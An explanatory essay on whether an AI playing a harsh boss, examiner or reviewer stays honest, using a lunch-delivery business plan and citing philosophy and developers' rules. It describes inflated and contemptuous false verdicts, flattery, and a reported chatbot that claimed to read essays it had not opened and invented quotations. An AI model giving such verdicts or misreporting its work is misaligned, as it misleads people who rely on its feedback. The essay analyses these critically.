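# Honesty when an AI model is told to play a boss, examiner or reviewer

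## What an evaluator persona is, and where honesty comes in

People often ask an AI language model to review their work in the role of a ruthless boss, a strict examiner or a hostile peer reviewer. Such a role is an evaluator persona. A user can assign it in the chat, or a developer can build it into a product. Although the persona is invented, its review can have real consequences. For example, someone may borrow money because of what an invented boss said about their business plan. The honesty question is how far the boss's review may depart from what the model would otherwise report about the plan.

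### One plan, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "Be my ruthless boss and review this business plan." The plan is for an office lunch delivery service. The founder has interviewed forty office managers, and twenty-five of them want to try it. Each lunch sells for $12 and costs $5 in food, so she counts on a profit of $7. She has forgotten the courier, who costs $4 a lunch, and she has set aside no cash for slow months. An experienced small-business lender would give the plan about 6 out of 10, because the demand is real and the price covers both food and delivery, but the cost sheet needs redoing.

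The model could answer in any of these ways:

- An inflated reply: "I've fired people for bad stapling, so don't expect a hug. This is the real thing. 9 out of 10. Go and raise the money."
- A contemptuous reply: "Did you write this on the bus? There is nothing here worth keeping. 2 out of 10. Get out of my office."
- An accurate reply: "You forgot to pay the courier. Your $7 is $3, and one slow month finishes you. The interviews are solid, which is why I'm still reading. 6 out of 10. Fix the costs."

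All of them sound like a ruthless boss, but only the accurate one mentions the courier. They differ in three things a persona can change: the manner, which is how the boss phrases the judgment; the standard, which is how good the boss expects the work to be; and the verdict, which is what the boss says about the quality of the work.

Ordinary descriptions of critical characters mix up manner, standard and verdict. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), a study of probes that measure a model's internal states, includes a list of one-line personas. The "blunt advisor" gives direct feedback even when it is uncomfortable, which concerns manner. The "skeptic" demands stronger justification, which raises the standard. The "contrarian" pushes against agreement by default, which partly decides the verdict before the plan has been read. A user who asks for a ruthless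 boss could mean any of these, and seldom says which.

Gruff phrasing alone misleads almost nobody, since the user asked for it. It is also fairly easy to separate from content. *Persona-Pruner* (2026), which presents a method for building small role-playing models, creates training data by having a model rewrite an ordinary answer in a character's vocabulary and emotional tone while keeping the answer's core information. Applied to a review, this would give persona invariance, meaning that the verdict stays the same when only the manner changes. But the instructions also require the model to frame the answer through the character's worldview, and a ruthless boss's worldview may well include the belief that every plan is garbage.

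Manner does have some effect on what the user believes. In the inflated reply, the growling makes the 9 more persuasive because people assume that a boss like that doesn't hand out praise. An insult can also contain a false claim, such as "There is nothing here worth keeping" about a plan with twenty-five interested customers.

A stricter standard, by contrast, can be honest if the reviewer states it. Suppose the boss had answered, "I fund one plan in fifty, and by that bar this is a 3." The number is well below the lender's 6, but the founder can see the bar and allow for it. If the boss gave the same 3 without stating the bar, she would assume the ordinary scale and might abandon a plan that needed only an afternoon's work on a spreadsheet.

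A false verdict is harder to defend. Neither the 9 nor the 2 reflects an unusual standard, so both are wrong about the plan. The 9 is three points too high and the 2 is four points too low. The founder can't correct for the error, because she presumably asked for a score because she couldn't tell a 6 from a 9 herself. The remaining defence is that a fictional boss's 9 is not really anyone's claim, and the strength of that defence depends on one's theory of pretence.

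### How a model comes to play the boss

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write a large cast of characters. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict what a manager in a novel or an examiner in a forum post will write next, it needs some internal model of managers and examiners, so it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers then refine one character, the helpful "Assistant", by reinforcing the responses they prefer. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits the case of a model told to play a boss reasonably well, because the model could already simulate bosses before it was asked to.

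A user can type the request, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user often never sees. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should behave, permits businesses that build on Claude to give it a persona with its own name and personality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a distinction close to the one between manner and verdict: context alone may shift a model's tone, but only an explicit instruction may override its default of truthfulness. "Be my ruthless boss" explicitly assigns a role without giving any instruction about truth.

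Post-training pushes a model in this position toward answers that people like, which often means praise, while the role pushes it toward severity. Neither push depends on whether the courier is in the cost sheet. Developers also reward accuracy where they can check it, but tests of role-play may leave it out. The grading prompt in *Persona-Pruner* scores replies from 0 to 100 only on consistency with the character's values, preferences and voice, so the contemptuous reply could score very well.

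### Lying, misleading and being wrong

The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. An actor who delivers a false line on stage normally doesn't intend anyone to believe it, and so isn't lying. A husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good when he thinks it's ugly meets all four conditions, so his white lie is still a lie. If the founder is about to take that 9 to a bank, the inflated reply looks more like the husband's statement than the actor's.

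The definition depends on what the speaker believes, so a speaker can be honest and wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. If a model would also give the lunch plan a 9 when asked plainly, with no mention of a boss, the inflated reply is a mistake rather than a lie.

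It may be unclear what a language model "believes", particularly when it is playing someone else. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) offer a workable substitute in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They ask the model each question five times in its ordinary assistant role, with no incentive to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its default belief. They count any statement that contradicts this default belief as a lie, even when it suits the character, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

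The method works less well on the founder's plan. If the model gave five plain reviews with scores around 6, a 9 from the boss would contradict the model's own view. But von Klinski and colleagues used yes-or-no facts and characters such as a flat-earther, and kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. A business plan has no answer key, and a 7 would be as defensible as a 6, so the method can expose a three-point gap but not a one-point gap. It also settles by definition whether words spoken in a role count as the speaker's claims, which philosophers dispute.

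A true statement can mislead. The philosopher Jennifer Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example of Bill Clinton's remark about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." Read strictly as present tense, the sentence was true if the affair had ended, but it invited hearers to conclude that there had never been one. The boss can mislead the founder in the same way by growling, "Your interviews are better than most I see," and never mentioning the courier, so she leaves thinking the plan is sound.

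A harsh persona is more likely to mislead in the other direction. It can list six real faults, leave out the interviews, and let the founder conclude that the plan is hopeless, even though every sentence is true. She knows the list is partial if she asked only for faults, but not if she asked for a review.

### Sycophancy, calibration and discrimination

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy. Most research on it has looked at models that agree too readily. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, study praise separately, because a model can disagree with someone while flattering them. On their account, whether praise is excessive depends on the quality of the work and the person's expected ability. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who solves a similar one.

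They put this in a formula. Let V be the quality of the contribution and E the expected ability of the person, each between 0 and 1. Warranted praise W rises with the gap V − E, up to a ceiling. If P is the praise that the model actually gives, the excess is

max(0, P − W).

The lunch plan has a V of about 0.6. For a first-time founder with an expected ability of 0.4, the gap is +0.2 and some warmth is in order. The same warmth would be too much for a veteran with an expected ability of 0.8, because the gap is then −0.2. Expected ability can reasonably change how warmly the boss speaks, but the boss should still report that the plan is a 6 in both cases.

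The formula also has a floor at zero, so a response with too little praise counts as having no feedback inflation, the habit of judging work as better than it is. That suits a measure of flattery, but it means that the contemptuous reply passes, even though its score of 2 is further from the truth than the inflated 9. Removing feedback inflation is therefore not enough to produce a good reviewer.

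The founder needs calibrated critique, with severity and stated confidence that both match the work. Anthropic asks Claude not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and a ruthless voice makes that difficult because ruthless people rarely say "probably". The courier is certainly missing from the cost sheet, as anyone can check. But whether twenty-five interested managers will become paying customers is a guess, and a calibrated boss has to admit that, however gruffly.

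Discrimination is the ability to tell better work from worse, or flawed work from sound. If three plans deserve 4, 6 and 8, a boss who gives them 2, 4 and 6 gets every score wrong but the order right, and anyone who knows the habit can add two points. This is a severity shift. A boss who gives all three a 6 is right on average, but the scores are useless for choosing between the plans. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models grade 600 Korean essays and used one statistic to measure how far their scores were from human graders' scores and another to measure agreement on the ranking. A strict role harmed the accuracy of the scores far more than the agreement on ranking. A founder with a single plan has no ranking to use, and she can't tell from one low score whether the plan is weak or the boss is severe.

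### Four uses of a ruthless boss

How much a false verdict matters depends on what the user is doing. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) treats an act as honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in achieving the purpose of an activity. In poker, stacking the deck gives the players reason to distrust one another as players. Bluffing is deceptive but gives them no such reason, because they sat down to a game that includes it.

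One common use is practice, such as a mock interview. *Conversation Coach* (2026) is a voice system for rehearsing difficult workplace conversations. The model plays an employee whom the user criticizes, and the developers' grading prompt checks that it stays in character throughout. Unfairness can be part of such an exercise. If an interviewer sneers at a good answer in a role-play the user chose, the sneer does little harm unless the user mistakes it for a sincere assessment.

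An evaluator persona can also give real feedback on real work, as in the founder's case if she means to act on the review. The purpose is then to find out how good the plan is. A false 9 defeats that purpose even if the model plays the boss well, so it belongs in the same category as the stacked deck.

The rules are looser for entertainment. OpenAI says, for example, that if a user asks for a roast (a comic string of insults), the model should generally put that request ahead of its default against abuse. The contemptuous reply is a passable roast, and its score of 2 doesn't deceive anyone who reads it as a joke.

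The remaining use is scoring work for someone other than its author, such as a school that grades essays or a developer who compares the outputs of several models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes a small test where he told a model to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" of other models' explanations because its ordinary scores were too generous to separate them. The manner is irrelevant here because nobody's feelings are at stake, but the standard matters a great deal, since the people affected may never learn that a persona was involved.

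Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a case in which Moritz tells two friends, Kin and Bella, to meet at 16:15. Kin knows he means 16:30 and is naming the earlier time because Bella is always late. The same sentence is honest toward Kin and dishonest toward Bella. A strict grader's low score can likewise be honest toward the administrator who wrote the prompt but dishonest toward the applicant who receives it, because only the administrator knows how harsh the scale is.

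Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also point out that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, which leaves it unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. The founder's request, "Be my ruthless boss and review this business plan", raises the same difficulty. It could come from someone rehearsing for a meeting, someone who wants a laugh, or someone about to sign a lease, and a user can shift between these purposes within a few messages. Mistaking a serious request for a joke is worse than the reverse, which only spoils the joke, because the founder may sign a lease after the model rates the plan a 9.

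## Whether an in-character verdict counts as an assertion

When an AI playing a boss gives a plan a 9, one defence is that nobody is claiming the plan deserves it, just as an actor on a stage isn't asserting his lines. If the comparison holds, the 9 can't be a lie, however weak the plan is.

### The actor's defence

The standard version of this defence comes from Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*. He compares a newspaper report with an Iris Murdoch novel that opens on a lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden. The reporter makes assertions, so she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, must be able to give evidence for it, and commits herself to believing it. If she fails, readers can call her wrong, careless or a liar. Murdoch uses the same sort of sentences, with the words in their ordinary meanings, but she has none of these obligations, so readers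 can't object that the lieutenant never existed.

According to Searle, Murdoch only pretends to assert. Someone who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving people, but someone who does so in a game of charades is not, because everyone knows it is a game. Fiction is like charades in that author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments. Actors pretend to make their characters' statements in much the same way. A pretended assertion, then, is a statement that someone makes as part of an open pretence, without putting it forward as true. In a sincere assertion, the speaker puts forward what they believe to be true.

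The ruthless boss seems to fit. The founder set up the game herself and knows there is no real boss or office, so it would be silly to accuse the model of lying when it writes "I've fired people for bad stapling."

Philosophers disagree about why the actor isn't lying. Some think he doesn't intend to deceive. Others think he asserts nothing, as Philip Sidney held of the poet, who "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". The two explanations usually agree, but they differ on a propagandist who writes a novel to spread a false belief about a real minority. His novel can contain lies on the first view, because he intends to deceive, but not on the second, because a novelist asserts nothing even when he hopes readers will believe him. The inflated 9 raises the same problem, since it is part of a game but the founder may well believe it afterwards.

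### The plan is real

The main objection comes from Searle's own account. Novels refer to many real things, and authors can get them wrong. If Sherlock Holmes and Watson take an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, but he hasn't made one just because Dr Watson never existed. Searle identifies an author's commitments by asking what would count as a mistake. He also thinks novels can contain outright assertions, such as the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* about happy and unhappy families.

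By this test, only some of what the boss says is pretence. The boss can mention stapling dismissals that never happened without making a mistake, but counting a profit of $7 on a lunch that earns $3 is a mistake. The plan is real even though it appears in a fiction, as Baker Street is, and the founder still has to run the business when the game is over.

One possible reply is that the 9 may be the boss's mistake, just as a novelist can have a fool praise a terrible restaurant that really exists, and the mistake belongs to the fool. That would be a good answer if the founder had asked for a scene about a boss with poor judgment, but she asked for a review of her business plan. Searle holds that author and reader reach an understanding about how far a story may depart from the facts, and her request suggests that the facts about the plan still count. The request was only one line long, though,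 so this is a guess about what she meant.

Marsili (2023), in *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth*, takes a position between the two. He argues that fictions can't assert anything about the real world but can indirectly communicate that what they recount is true. One test of whether a speaker has asserted a claim or only suggested it is whether they can take it back without contradicting themselves. A friend who tells the founder over coffee, "Your plan is a 9," can't add, "I didn't mean it's any good." A novelist who gets a real battle wrong can say that the detail was only there for colour. The boss's 9 is closer to the novelist's case, because "I was in character, and it's really a 6" is not a contradiction, though it is a poor excuse if the founder has already signed for the loan. On this view, the 9 misleads her but is not a lie.

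People also learn true things from fiction, and there would be little point in asking an invented boss for a review if they didn't, but it is hard to know which things to believe. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) gives the example of someone who watches *Fargo* and comes to believe that Fargo is in North Dakota and that the film is based on true events. The first belief is correct, but the second comes from the film's opening caption, which is part of the fiction. The founder is in the same position as that viewer if the boss catches the missing courier and then gives the plan a 9 anyway.

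Mallory borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's distinction between content-oriented and prop-oriented make-believe. Make-believe is content-oriented when children pretend that the carpet is lava, because they are interested in the lava itself. It is prop-oriented when someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, because the listener imagines a boot in order to find Crotone. The founder's game is also prop-oriented if she is pretending to have a boss in order to learn about her plan.

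### The reliance test in four cases

This suggests a practical test, the reliance test, with two questions. What does the user reasonably expect to rely on once the game is over? Would she feel deceived if she learned that the verdict was not the model's best estimate? OpenAI's written rules use a similar idea of when a person can reasonably expect the truth. An advantage of the test is that nobody needs to know what the model intended.

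If the founder asks for a roast and the model gives her plan a 2, the actor's defence works for the score, because she expects exaggeration. It works less well for the faults the model names, because a good roast picks on something real. If the model mocks her for never speaking to a customer when she has interviewed forty office managers, she may wonder whether the interviews were any use.

Unfairness can be part of the exercise in a mock interview, so if the model plays a loan officer who sighs at the founder's answer, she wouldn't feel deceived to learn later that the answer was good. But if she then asks, "How did I do?", she is no longer rehearsing and wants information. If the loan officer replies, still in character, "You'd get the loan," she will rely on that, perhaps by not preparing any further.

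An examiner's mark is harder to classify because the role is part of the question. Suppose a student asks for a mark from a strict examiner and gets 52 out of 100. He wants the model's best estimate of what a strict examiner would give, not its own opinion of the essay. Searle calls statements like this serious discourse about fiction. "Holmes never got married" is true of the stories, and anyone can check it, although Holmes never existed. "A strict examiner would give this 52" is also a serious claim about an imaginary person, and the student can compare it with real mark schemes. If the model estimated that a strict examiner would give 65 and took off 13 marks to sound fierce, it has deceived him, even though he asked for strictness.

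In the last case, a journal editor has a model play a hostile reviewer and forwards its score to the paper's author. Searle's harmless kind of pretence needs conventions that both sides share, but only the editor knows about the role. The author expects the journal's honest opinion and would feel deceived to learn that the model had been told to be hostile. It hardly matters whether the model asserted anything, because the editor made an assertion when he passed the score off as the journal's judgment.

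The reliance test is easier to apply from outside the conversation than from within it, where the purpose of a request may be unclear. The test also needs the word "reasonably", because some people would take even the catapult example seriously.

### Lies, misleading verdicts and bullshit

A verdict that fails the reliance test may be a mistake, a lie or merely misleading, like true praise for the interviews that leaves out the courier. To tell a mistake from a lie, we need to know whether a model keeps its own estimate while playing someone else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and separate true statements from false ones. Llama 3.3 70B played ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. With a prompt alone,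 the model answered every question about its identity in character, but its internal representation of truth changed little.

Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers per persona didn't change much either. Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims with a probe, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Scores for false claims that the character would have believed, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, rose by only 0.05. The role still had some effect, because these claims did better on the probe than other false claims on the same topics. A more thorough method of character training raised their scores by 0.124, and the model then defended them under challenge 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning.

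So a model that has only been told to play a ruthless boss probably still represents the courier as missing, whatever the boss says about the budget. This is less certain if a developer has trained the boss persona into the model. The result also may not apply to the 9, because a score out of ten is not a question of fact like whether the aether exists.

Even a clear gap between the model's estimate and its words wouldn't prove that it meant to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that when a prompt leads a model to say false things, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive or has read the prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character, without trying to make anyone believe anything. When the researchers asked models how plausible the scenarios in the MASK honesty test were, larger and newer models generally found most of them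 unconvincing. A model that thinks the whole scene is invented may not intend to deceive anyone, but the founder can still be misled if the model wrongly assumes she is part of the scene.

The ruthless boss may also be bullshitting rather than lying. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. Theatrical severity can easily be bullshit in this sense. The boss gives the plan a 2 because ruthless bosses give 2s, and would have done so even if the budget had included the courier. A boss who gives every plan a 2 will be right about the terrible ones, but the founder still has no reason to believe him.

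A language model's output can be unconnected to the truth whether or not the model can care about the truth. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots routinely produce apologies simply because they echo the kinds of things people say. Chatbots could produce insults in the same way.

Praise can also be bullshit. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) shows this with a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It promised to read them as an editor or agent would, then called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was actually reading the essays, it said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that a word like "stunning" normally expresses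 the speaker's own taste and requires acquaintance with the work. The same is true of "garbage". A model can write a harsh review or a flattering one without opening the file, although the harsh one seems more independent.

### Do chatbots assert anything?

The argument so far assumes that a model could make a sincere assertion if it dropped the role. Many philosophers doubt that it could.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". In their view, even the helpful assistant is a character with no true voice behind it, so the chatbot can't literally lie or be sincerely mistaken. They still use the model's behaviour to distinguish three ways it can produce falsehoods. If the model is making things up, its answers vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character with outdated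 information, they stay much the same. If it is playing a deceiver, they may be steady within one conversation but change with the listener, as when a crooked car dealer misstates a car's age to one buyer and its mileage to another. They were writing about models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how well their account fits models after it.

Mallory goes further and holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless. Users treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe, much as they "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and "trust" its answer. They can do this without being deluded, and can learn things from it. On this account, the report "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false, but it still helps people get to the cinema on time.

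On the other side, Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to switch between modes, and people worry about false statements in a factual answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots defend and explain their claims, and withdraw them when shown to be wrong, as people who make assertions are expected to do.

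Critics reply that assertion takes more than this, and may require understanding, beliefs and intentions, or the ability to keep track of what the listener thinks. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) add that a speaker must be open to sanction, so losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a complaints button. After enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody has punished it, and it still doesn't assert that the room is cold.

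Williams and Bayne take a middle position they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today isn't quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing more than making a noise. Chatbots may likewise have only some of the features of a speaker who asserts, or have them only partly. Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's view because it makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator a matter of how convincing the pretence is. The middle position seems the most reasonable of these. Researchers have used probes to find internal states that track truth and affect what models output. That is more than a calculator has, but it falls well short of showing that a model has beliefs in the full sense.

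The case of the ruthless boss doesn't depend on who is right. The actor's defence needs a contrast between pretended and sincere assertion. An actor's lines are pretence partly because he can also stop the play and tell the audience that the theatre is on fire. If a model can never assert anything, its ordinary review of the lunch plan is no more an assertion than the boss's review, so the role gives it no extra excuse. If a model can assert something, even partly, the reliance test applies and the founder's 9 fails it. Shanahan and colleagues say that learning the chatbot was only playing a role would be "little consolation" to a user tricked into sending real money.

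### What remains if models assert nothing

Even if the sceptics are right that a model can't lie to the founder, the sentence "This plan adds up" can still be false. Stone and Stojnić argue that a sentence gets its meaning from the conventions of the language, whatever the speaker had in mind, so someone who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false. They argue that chatbot output has its ordinary meaning in the same way, and they treat whether the chatbot asserts anything as a separate question. Even on Mallory's view, a calculator that gives 5 for two plus two is no use for arithmetic, although nobody would call it a liar.

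The founder needs a verdict that depends on her plan. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) uses the term "quasi-assertion" for the output of a system without real beliefs or intentions. It raises the possibility that such output can pass on knowledge as long as the system's information reliably causes the sentence. If the role fixes the score before the model reads the plan, she can't learn anything about the plan from the score. Theatrical severity is bullshit because of this same failing, which is a failing whether or not there is a speaker to blame.

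It is less clear who owes her a reliable verdict. One proposal treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. The child speaks, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious counterpart to the father, since nobody at the company decided what to say about lunch deliveries. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also finds that proxy accounts leave gaps, and suggests that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He must then either deny that chatbots really speak or accept that people need a broader notion of responsibility.

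Evaluator personas are often an easier case than chatbots in general. If a tutoring company tells a model to be a strict examiner and sells the marks to students, the company has endorsed those marks in advance and should answer for them. The same is true of the editor who forwards the hostile reviewer's score. When the founder assigns the role herself, she bears some responsibility for how she uses the answer, but she has no control over how the model was trained to produce it. The developer has that control, and is therefore responsible for making sure that a request for a ruthless tone doesn't also change the model's calculations.

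## What developers' written rules require

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Its clauses on lying, flattery and conflicting instructions determine much, but not all, of what a model playing a ruthless boss may tell the founder about her lunch delivery plan.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganized it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.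 The more detailed clauses of the October 2025 edition are therefore still a fair guide to how OpenAI's rules apply to a persona.

### Who can override what

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines. A higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level a later message overrides an earlier one.

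OpenAI also assigns a level to each of the Spec's rules, and it puts many of them at low levels so that people can change them. Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a user-level default, whereas hints and context can also override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

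A model told to play a ruthless boss can be sarcastic because the role implies it. The role alone doesn't permit false verdicts, though, because "Do not lie" is a user-level default. Similarly, pirates have a reputation for lying, but a sailor who asks a model playing a pirate for tomorrow's tide times still wants the right ones.

Hedging is less clear-cut. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists expressing uncertainty and stating assumptions as only guidelines in the February 2025 edition, so a model playing a boss who would never say "probably" can leave the word out. But the model breaks the user-level rule if it promises the founder that all twenty-five interested managers will become customers, because it doesn't know that. Making stated assumptions only a guideline is more of a problem, because the model could leave an unusually high bar unmentioned as part of the boss's gruff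 character.

### Lies, white lies and satire

OpenAI's "Do not lie" rule covers both false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. It makes no exception for white lies. So by default, the model may not give the founder a 9 to spare her feelings, or praise her interviews while keeping quiet about the courier.

The rules leave some room for tact. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI approves a reply that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, since the user may be a child, or a parent with a child listening. The answer is evasive but not false. The equivalent for the founder might be "Some lenders would love this plan." That would harm her, because she asked to find out whether the plan works, and there is no child to protect from a direct answer.

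In another of OpenAI's examples, the model can make up statistics for a piece of satire without lying, because nobody expects the figures to be true. This matters for personas because a statement that isn't a lie needs no explicit instruction to override the rule against lying. As under the reliance test, the score in a roast is acceptable but the founder's review isn't.

### The haiku with a plain fault

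"Don't be sycophantic" is also a user-level default. For objective questions, OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The missing courier is such a fact, so the founder should hear about it whether she asks for a boss, a friend or no character at all. This rule comes close to requiring persona invariance, at least for facts. For subjective questions, OpenAI wants the model to explain its interpretation and assumptions. A score out of ten is partly subjective, so the boss ought to give his reasons and the standard he used along with the number.

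Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's written rules, people who ask for a critique of their work should get a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder quoted the line at the time in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

The Spec illustrates the point with a user's haiku. OpenAI marks one possible reply as a violation because it leaves out a plain fault in the poem. This standard is demanding because a reply can fail it even when very little is at stake and the reply contains no false sentence. By that standard, silence about the courier is also a violation.

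The haiku example is about feedback that leaves out a fault. A harsh boss who doesn't mention the interviews is hardly flattering the founder, but "Do not lie" still applies if the omission gives the founder a false picture of the plan. One could also argue that false harshness is a form of sycophancy, because someone who asks for cruelty may be pleased to get it, and a model that invents faults to oblige her puts her pleasure ahead of accuracy. The October 2026 edition supports this reading. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

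### Four prompts

A student who sends an essay with the instruction "Act as a tough examiner" has explicitly asked for a role and a strict standard. The model breaks no rule by giving a lower mark than a lenient examiner would. But the student hasn't asked it to invent grammar mistakes or to mark lower than a strict examiner would.

The role itself could arguably count as explicit permission to misjudge, because the student knows that tough examiners are sometimes unfair and chose one anyway. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message can also make an earlier instruction at the same level irrelevant by changing the context of the request, and starting a role-play arguably does that.

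The pirate example is a strong reason to reject this argument. OpenAI treats a character's habits as only implied by the role, and an implied instruction can't override a user-level rule. If assigning a role counted as explicit permission for whatever the character might do, the distinction between explicit and implicit instructions would disappear. OpenAI's March 2026 distinction between tone and truthfulness also supports rejecting the argument.

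But the wording of the role can change the answer. "Play a boss who hates every plan he reads, however good" explicitly requests an unfair verdict. "Play a hostile reviewer" is harder to interpret, because some people use "hostile" to mean biased and others use it to mean thorough. The clauses don't settle which meaning the model should assume.

The prompt "Be brutal" assigns no role, and most people who use it probably mean "be brutally honest", which asks for more truth. OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction and, if that is unclear, to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions or asking a question if necessary. A rough tone with an accurate verdict is a safe guess because it suits nearly everyone who uses the prompt. It is less clear whether the model may leave out a plan's strengths, since "brutal" can also mean "only the faults". The model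 can address this by saying, "I'm only listing the problems."

If a founder says "Tell me it is terrible whatever you think" about her plan, OpenAI's text settles what the model should do. The instruction is explicit, so it overrides the default, and she can't be deceived by a verdict she dictated. She may want the harsh verdict to practise keeping her temper. The model can still object. OpenAI compares it to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. The October 2026 edition adds that the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, but shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. The model could say once that the plan is better than terrible, and then give the verdict she asked for.

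It can be hard to tell when the permission ends. Suppose the founder comes back the next morning and asks, "Should I sign the lease?" When it is hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward assuming that the earlier context still applies, using common sense about things like the time between messages. If the model applied this carelessly, it would answer as the boss and call the plan terrible when she is deciding whether to sign. A question about a real lease is a change of subject, and the model should answer it sincerely.

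A developer might instruct a model to praise every customer's work. Developers can explicitly override user-level defaults, and their instructions outrank the customer's. But customers usually can't see those instructions, so they may believe praise that the developer dictated.

Whether the model can obey honestly depends largely on how the developer words the instruction. "Praise every customer's work" doesn't forbid criticism, so the model can praise the interviews and then mention the courier. "Rate every plan 9 or higher and never mention a problem" does forbid it. If the founder asks a model under that second instruction for an honest opinion, her request conflicts with an instruction of higher authority.

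OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. That makes sense for a recipe app that refuses to discuss sports, because users notice the refusal and can go elsewhere. The theory works badly for inflated feedback, because a founder who gets a false score of 9 has no reason to leave and may recommend the service to her friends.

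The Spec's red-line principles, which apply to every deployment, include a promise not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That would seem to cover a company that praises bad business plans in order to sell loans to the people who wrote them. It might not cover a company that gives everyone a 9 just to be nice, and the text draws no clear line between the two. Another of OpenAI's examples suggests a sensible solution. A shop's model has been told not to volunteer competitors' products. When a customer asks for one, the model says it can't sell it and offers something similar. A model told only to praise could likewise tell the founder that the service offers encouragement and not assessment, so that she knows to ask someone else.

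More examples of this kind would help. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 edition is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A model told to play a hostile reviewer of a real paper would be a good difficult case to add.

### When the user asks for a cheerleader

The EUDAIMONIA benchmark, which measures sycophancy among other things, is more permissive about roles. Its scoring doesn't count praise as sycophancy when the user asked for a cheerleader.

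There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who asks for a cheerleader knows roughly what to expect, and marking the model down for cheering in a benchmark would penalize it for following instructions. It would also be patronizing to make someone who wants encouragement the night before a marathon hear about her poor training first.

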